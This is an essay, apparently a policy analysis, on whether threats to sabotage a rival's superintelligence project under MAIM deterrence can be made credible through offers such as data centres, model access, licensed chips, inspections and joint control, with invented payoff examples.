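The demand behind a strike may not stop at a single project. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If the leading state abandoned recursive AI development but kept its lead through ordinary research, it would have done what its rivals asked and would still have the advantage they feared. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by MAIM's proponents, also describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. A Chinese official could reasonably take that as a statement of wider aims.

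A promise from one rival also does not bind the others. Any state that considers a project unacceptably risky may try to disable it, so a government that satisfied the United States could still face sabotage by Russia. In Pauly's terms, every other state with sufficiently skilled hackers is a potential spoiler.

Secrecy weakens the assurance further. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who was responsible. That may be true of the threat, but a state cannot credibly promise to stop an attack that it denies making, and a target that cannot identify its attacker does not know whose assurance it needs. An open attack carries a greater risk of war, but it allows the attacker to explain what it wants.

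Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with America's continuing "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran is a poor model for reassurance, because it came under attack twice while it was negotiating. They also write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A target could doubt an attacker's promise to stop at one site for much the same reason.

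### Would the threat work at all?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the inequality used for the nuclear cases, the target complies if (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *V*, where *p* is the chance of punishment if it defies, *q* is the chance of punishment if it complies, *C* is what it loses if punished, and *V* is the project's value. If the target would lose only the project to sabotage, *C* equals *V*. Since *p* − *q* cannot be more than 1, the left side can never exceed the right, so the threat would fail even if the target were certain that defiance would bring an attack and compliance would bring safety.

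An offer could make up the difference. When *C* equals *V*, its expected benefit must exceed (1 − *p* + *q*) × *V*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, that threshold is 30% of the project's value. If the target doubts the assurance and puts *q* at 0.5, the threshold rises to 70%.

RAND's objection applies better to hacking than to missiles. A missile would also destroy buildings and chips that could have been used for other work, and might kill the staff, so *C* would be well above *V*. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat can be useful even if the project continues, because the target has to spend money protecting the project and may choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack.

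In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival would dare to attack. They note that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. AI developers can also advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

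Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates most of these dangers, with or without MAIM. They consider recursion a clear enough line and think deliberate vagueness can also deter. American generals have not specified which cyberattacks on infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. But a government can avoid that response by not attacking the power grid, whereas an AI developer that keeps making progress cannot tell whether it is still far enough from the line to avoid a strike. Vagueness is therefore likely to weaken the assurance even when it strengthens the threat.

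Mazarr would rather drop the threat. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its society and its AI industry harder to damage. He accepts that the promises would not be enough on their own, because the two countries don't trust each other enough. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience. Mazarr's approach suits the slow, uneven AI progress he expects. It would do less to stop a rival that was about to begin a dangerous recursion, so a government might still consider a strike in that case.

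### Why an offer might be evidence of limited aims

A coercer that had decided to threaten a strike could add an offer for the following reason:

1. The coercer says that it wants one project stopped and nothing more.
2. A coercer that wanted to dominate the target would not strengthen the target's economy.
3. This coercer is strengthening it, at a continuing cost to itself.
4. Its claim of limited aims is therefore more likely to be true.

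This argument is an inference from the nuclear cases and the logic of signalling, and the case for MAIM does not rest on it. The technology researcher Eric Drexler makes a related argument in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). He proposes pressuring a rival towards an outcome that is good for both sides, and says the mutual benefit makes the coercer's intentions more credible.

Drexler illustrates the choice between cooperating and racing with invented payoffs. Cooperation is worth 95 to each side, while a race gives the winner 100 and the loser −100. On these numbers, a state should prefer the race only if it puts its chance of winning above 97.5%. But the main benefit he sees in cooperation is security, because he expects advanced AI to make defence much easier than attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have the advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on infrastructure.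 If they are right, Drexler's figure of 95 is too high, and the coercer would have to offer something else.

The target learns little from a coercer's claim of limited aims unless the coercer defines the project it wants stopped. A demand to "stop work at this site" is too narrow, because a developer can move its staff, code and chips to another building, while "stop dangerous AI research" is too broad. The coercer could name the activity it objects to and list the kinds of data centre it will leave alone.

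The offer should also specify how long the project must stay stopped. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined several earlier treaties, including nuclear, biological and naval weapons treaties, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a five-year limit on AI training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A coercer that accepted such a term would be promising not to hold the target back forever. However, Finke notes that developers may use any fixed time limit to prepare for a rush when it ends, which is a drawback for the coercer.

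The coercer's own behaviour is further evidence of its aims. If it says it fears a loss of control but continues its own recursion, the target can conclude that the coercer has another motive.

A coercer that wanted dominance might still strengthen the target's economy, either by providing services that made the target dependent or by paying generously to remove the one project that stood in its way, so such help would not prove that its aims were limited. The problem is worse in AI than in the nuclear cases because the gains may be so large. A government that expects superintelligence to make it supreme might think $50 billion a small price for slowing its only serious competitor.

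The premise is more plausible for benefits that would make domination harder. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a nation's power may come to depend on its stock of advanced AI chips. If so, a coercer that wanted to dominate would find it much harder to give away chips than money, and harder still to grant a veto over its own AI projects.

A target might learn little about a coercer's aims from an offer to share safety research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that sharing such research would signal cooperative intentions. They cite the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But they also say that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so even a coercer that sought dominance would have reason to share the research.

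Regular deliveries would give the target repeated evidence that the coercer's aims are limited, and the target could treat an unexplained halt as a warning of an attack. But a coercer planning a surprise attack would keep up the deliveries until the day it struck, so they would not protect the target in that case. American officials had arranged further talks with Iran before both attacks on the country.

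Even if the premises hold, the offer is evidence only of what the present US government wants, and only about AI. A Chinese government might believe that Washington would spare its data centres and still fear a war over Taiwan. Libya's experience suggests that a later president might attack for a different reason.

### One threatened strike and three offers

Suppose a state has a large training site where AI systems have begun to design their successors. A rival threatens to destroy the site in 60 days unless the state ends the project and admits inspectors. The state values the project at 50, would lose 100 in a strike, and thinks the chance of a strike is 0.8 if it refuses. All these numbers are invented.

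The target initially thinks the coercer is equally likely to have limited aims or to want dominance. In this simplified example, a coercer with limited aims never attacks a target that has complied, and one that wants dominance always does.

| What the coercer adds to the threat | Chance of attack after complying | Harm avoided by complying | Expected benefit from complying | Total, against a project worth 50 |
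|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that its aims are limited | 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 30, so the target refuses |
| Access to its best models, worth 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 40, so the target refuses |
| A civilian data centre, already delivered | 0.2 | 60 | 0 | 60, so the target complies |
| The data centre, then access to models | 0.2 | 60 | 16 | 76, so the target complies |

A coercer's statement that its aims are limited does not change what the target expects, because any coercer would make it. Access to AI models is attractive, but a coercer that wanted dominance could also offer it, then switch it off after the target had given up its project. The target therefore still sees an even chance of being attacked and an even chance of keeping the access.

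The data centre is better evidence of limited aims. In this example, every coercer with limited aims would deliver it, but only a quarter of those that wanted dominance would. Once it is running, the target estimates a one-in-five chance that the coercer wants dominance.

The target already has the data centre, so it would not gain that benefit by complying. A benefit delivered in advance works here only as evidence, so the table gives it no value in the fourth column. If providing the data centre also made the coercer look desperate to avoid a fight, and the target lowered its estimate of the chance of a strike from 0.8 to 0.65, the harm avoided by complying would fall to 45 and the target would refuse. The promise of model access would then matter, because it would add 16 and bring the total to 61.

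The gift could also matter after a strike. Suppose the target refuses, and the coercer destroys the training site but leaves the civilian data centre alone. The target then has to decide whether this was the whole attack or the beginning of a larger one. Suppose also that a coercer that wanted dominance would always have carried out the strike, and one with limited aims would have done so half the time. The strike then raises the chance that the coercer wants dominance from one in five to one in three if it had made the gift, and from one in two to two in three if it had made only a statement. The gift therefore leaves the target less alarmed than a statement would, though more alarmed than it was before the strike.

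### Access that the provider can cut off

If a target fears that the provider will cut off access, the simplest answer is to deliver the benefits in advance. But the coercer could then no longer take them back. The target could accept the data centre, continue the project and dare the coercer to attack. The coercer's voters would also see their government equipping a rival it had just threatened to bomb.

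Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar problem with sharing AI wealth within a country, because governments might later withhold the money. They suggest giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of computing power that only that person could use or rent out. A coercer could give the target's government such keys. But if the computers stayed on the coercer's territory, the coercer could still switch them off, so the target would be much safer with the computers on its own soil.

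### Computers that can do forbidden work

Computers in the target country could help it restart the project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that would need regular digital authorisation to keep working. Such chips could let a user run finished models but not train new ones, and could block connections to large numbers of other chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose these features mainly to stop smuggling, but a coercer could also use them to limit what the target can do with the chips it receives.

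Relying on such locks has two problems. First, a recursion consists largely of *running* AI systems that do research, so a ban on training would not prevent all the work the coercer feared. The limit on connecting chips would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that such features are perfectly secure, and the target's engineers would have years to study the hardware. Second, if the coercer issues the authorisations, it could withhold them to disable computers on the target's own soil.

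Joint control might reduce this danger. The chips could keep working by default, and stop only if inspectors reported a violation and a panel including neutral states agreed. This design extends the licensing idea and has not been tested. The coercer could no longer act quickly and alone, and the panel might hesitate while the target broke the rules.

The coercer could also release the chips in stages. A small first delivery would limit the damage if the target cheated, but it would be a weaker signal of limited aims, because a coercer that wanted dominance could also give up a small number of chips.

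### A target with nuclear weapons and its own AI industry

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and leading AI companies. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They add that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it saw the rival's AI systems undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then, there might be little time to deliver benefits or build trust.

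An offer could reduce the danger that the target mistakes a strike on an AI training site for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, though it cannot make the strike safe. The benefits would have to be in place before the crisis, so the coercer would have to provide them while it still hoped never to need the reassurance.

The coercer may also have little AI to offer. Wildeford and Delaney assume that China would make the threat, because the United States is ahead in AI, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. China could hardly persuade the United States by offering access to weaker models, but it could offer minerals, trade or a halt to its own most dangerous projects. The United States has more AI benefits to give, though China would probably value them less than North Korea valued reactors.

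Mutual restraint is probably the best remedy, since each side is doing something the other wants stopped. The country leading in AI would have to give up more. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States might not want to give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic, and that its politicians might describe a negotiated slowdown as giving in to blackmail.

### Checking that the project has stopped

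A coercer will not keep supplying benefits if it suspects the target has moved the project elsewhere. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Inspections would help, but the target may fear that inspectors are choosing sites for the next strike. The benefits can make this fear worse, because a data centre that reports how its owner uses it is also a means of spying.

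The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would reveal much less than human ones, if both sides could trust the software. Until they can, the coercer could release benefits in stages, each after a successful inspection. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so with yearly inspections a cheater could build a hidden site and use it for eight months before the next inspection. Inspections every month or two would give the coercer a better chance of catching construction in progress, as long as they covered undeclared sites.

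Frequent inspections would expose some of the coercer's own secrets, because a rival with nuclear weapons would probably insist on inspecting American sites in return. The coercer might also have to reveal what its spies already knew, as Pauly recommends.

Finke recommends letting a state leave an agreement at four months' notice, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that had started to build a frontier data centre. The coercer could promise to continue deliveries during the notice period. It would then have to support a rival for several months after the rival had announced it was leaving. But if the coercer withdrew, the target would have the same amount of time to restart its project before it lost the benefits.

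### A leader too powerful to hold to its promise

An offer is hardest to believe when the coercer stops its rival's project and continues its own. If it promises the rival a share of the profits from superintelligence, it may be so far ahead by the time they arrive that the rival cannot make it pay. North Korea could restart a reactor if it did not receive the oil it was promised, but a state ten years behind in AI might have no comparable response.

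Concern for its reputation might restrain the coercer. Finke expects this to be the main reason great powers would obey an AI agreement if they cannot shut down each other's computers. But he notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain. A state that could make everything it wanted at home, and defend itself without allies, would lose little by breaking its word.

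This pessimism depends on how AI develops. Mazarr expects progress to come gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country complete control. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead. They also mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. If it did, a coercer could perhaps prove that it would share the benefits. But the rival would need that proof before stopping its own project, and the technology may not exist by then.

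Joint control is a more direct remedy. Finke describes proposals in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. If a coercer failed to deliver the benefits it had promised, its rival could stop the coercer's most advanced work. An agreement would have to allow this explicitly, because the proposals are meant to enforce limits on AI, not the delivery of benefits. The coercer would also have to give a rival it distrusts the power to shut down its most valuable industry, perhaps over a false accusation.

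A single international project would go further by giving the coercer and its rival the same system. Finke warns that such a project could become powerful relative to any member state, and that a state whose participation was essential could keep the limits on AI in force by refusing to join. The coercer would also have to give up both its separate programme and its lead.

A coercer that accepted either arrangement would give up much of its ability to dominate, which would be better evidence of limited aims than offering a data centre or a payment. It would have to accept before its lead became decisive, while its own companies and generals were telling it that it could still win. If its government were willing to do that, the rival might well agree to stop without the threat of a strike.
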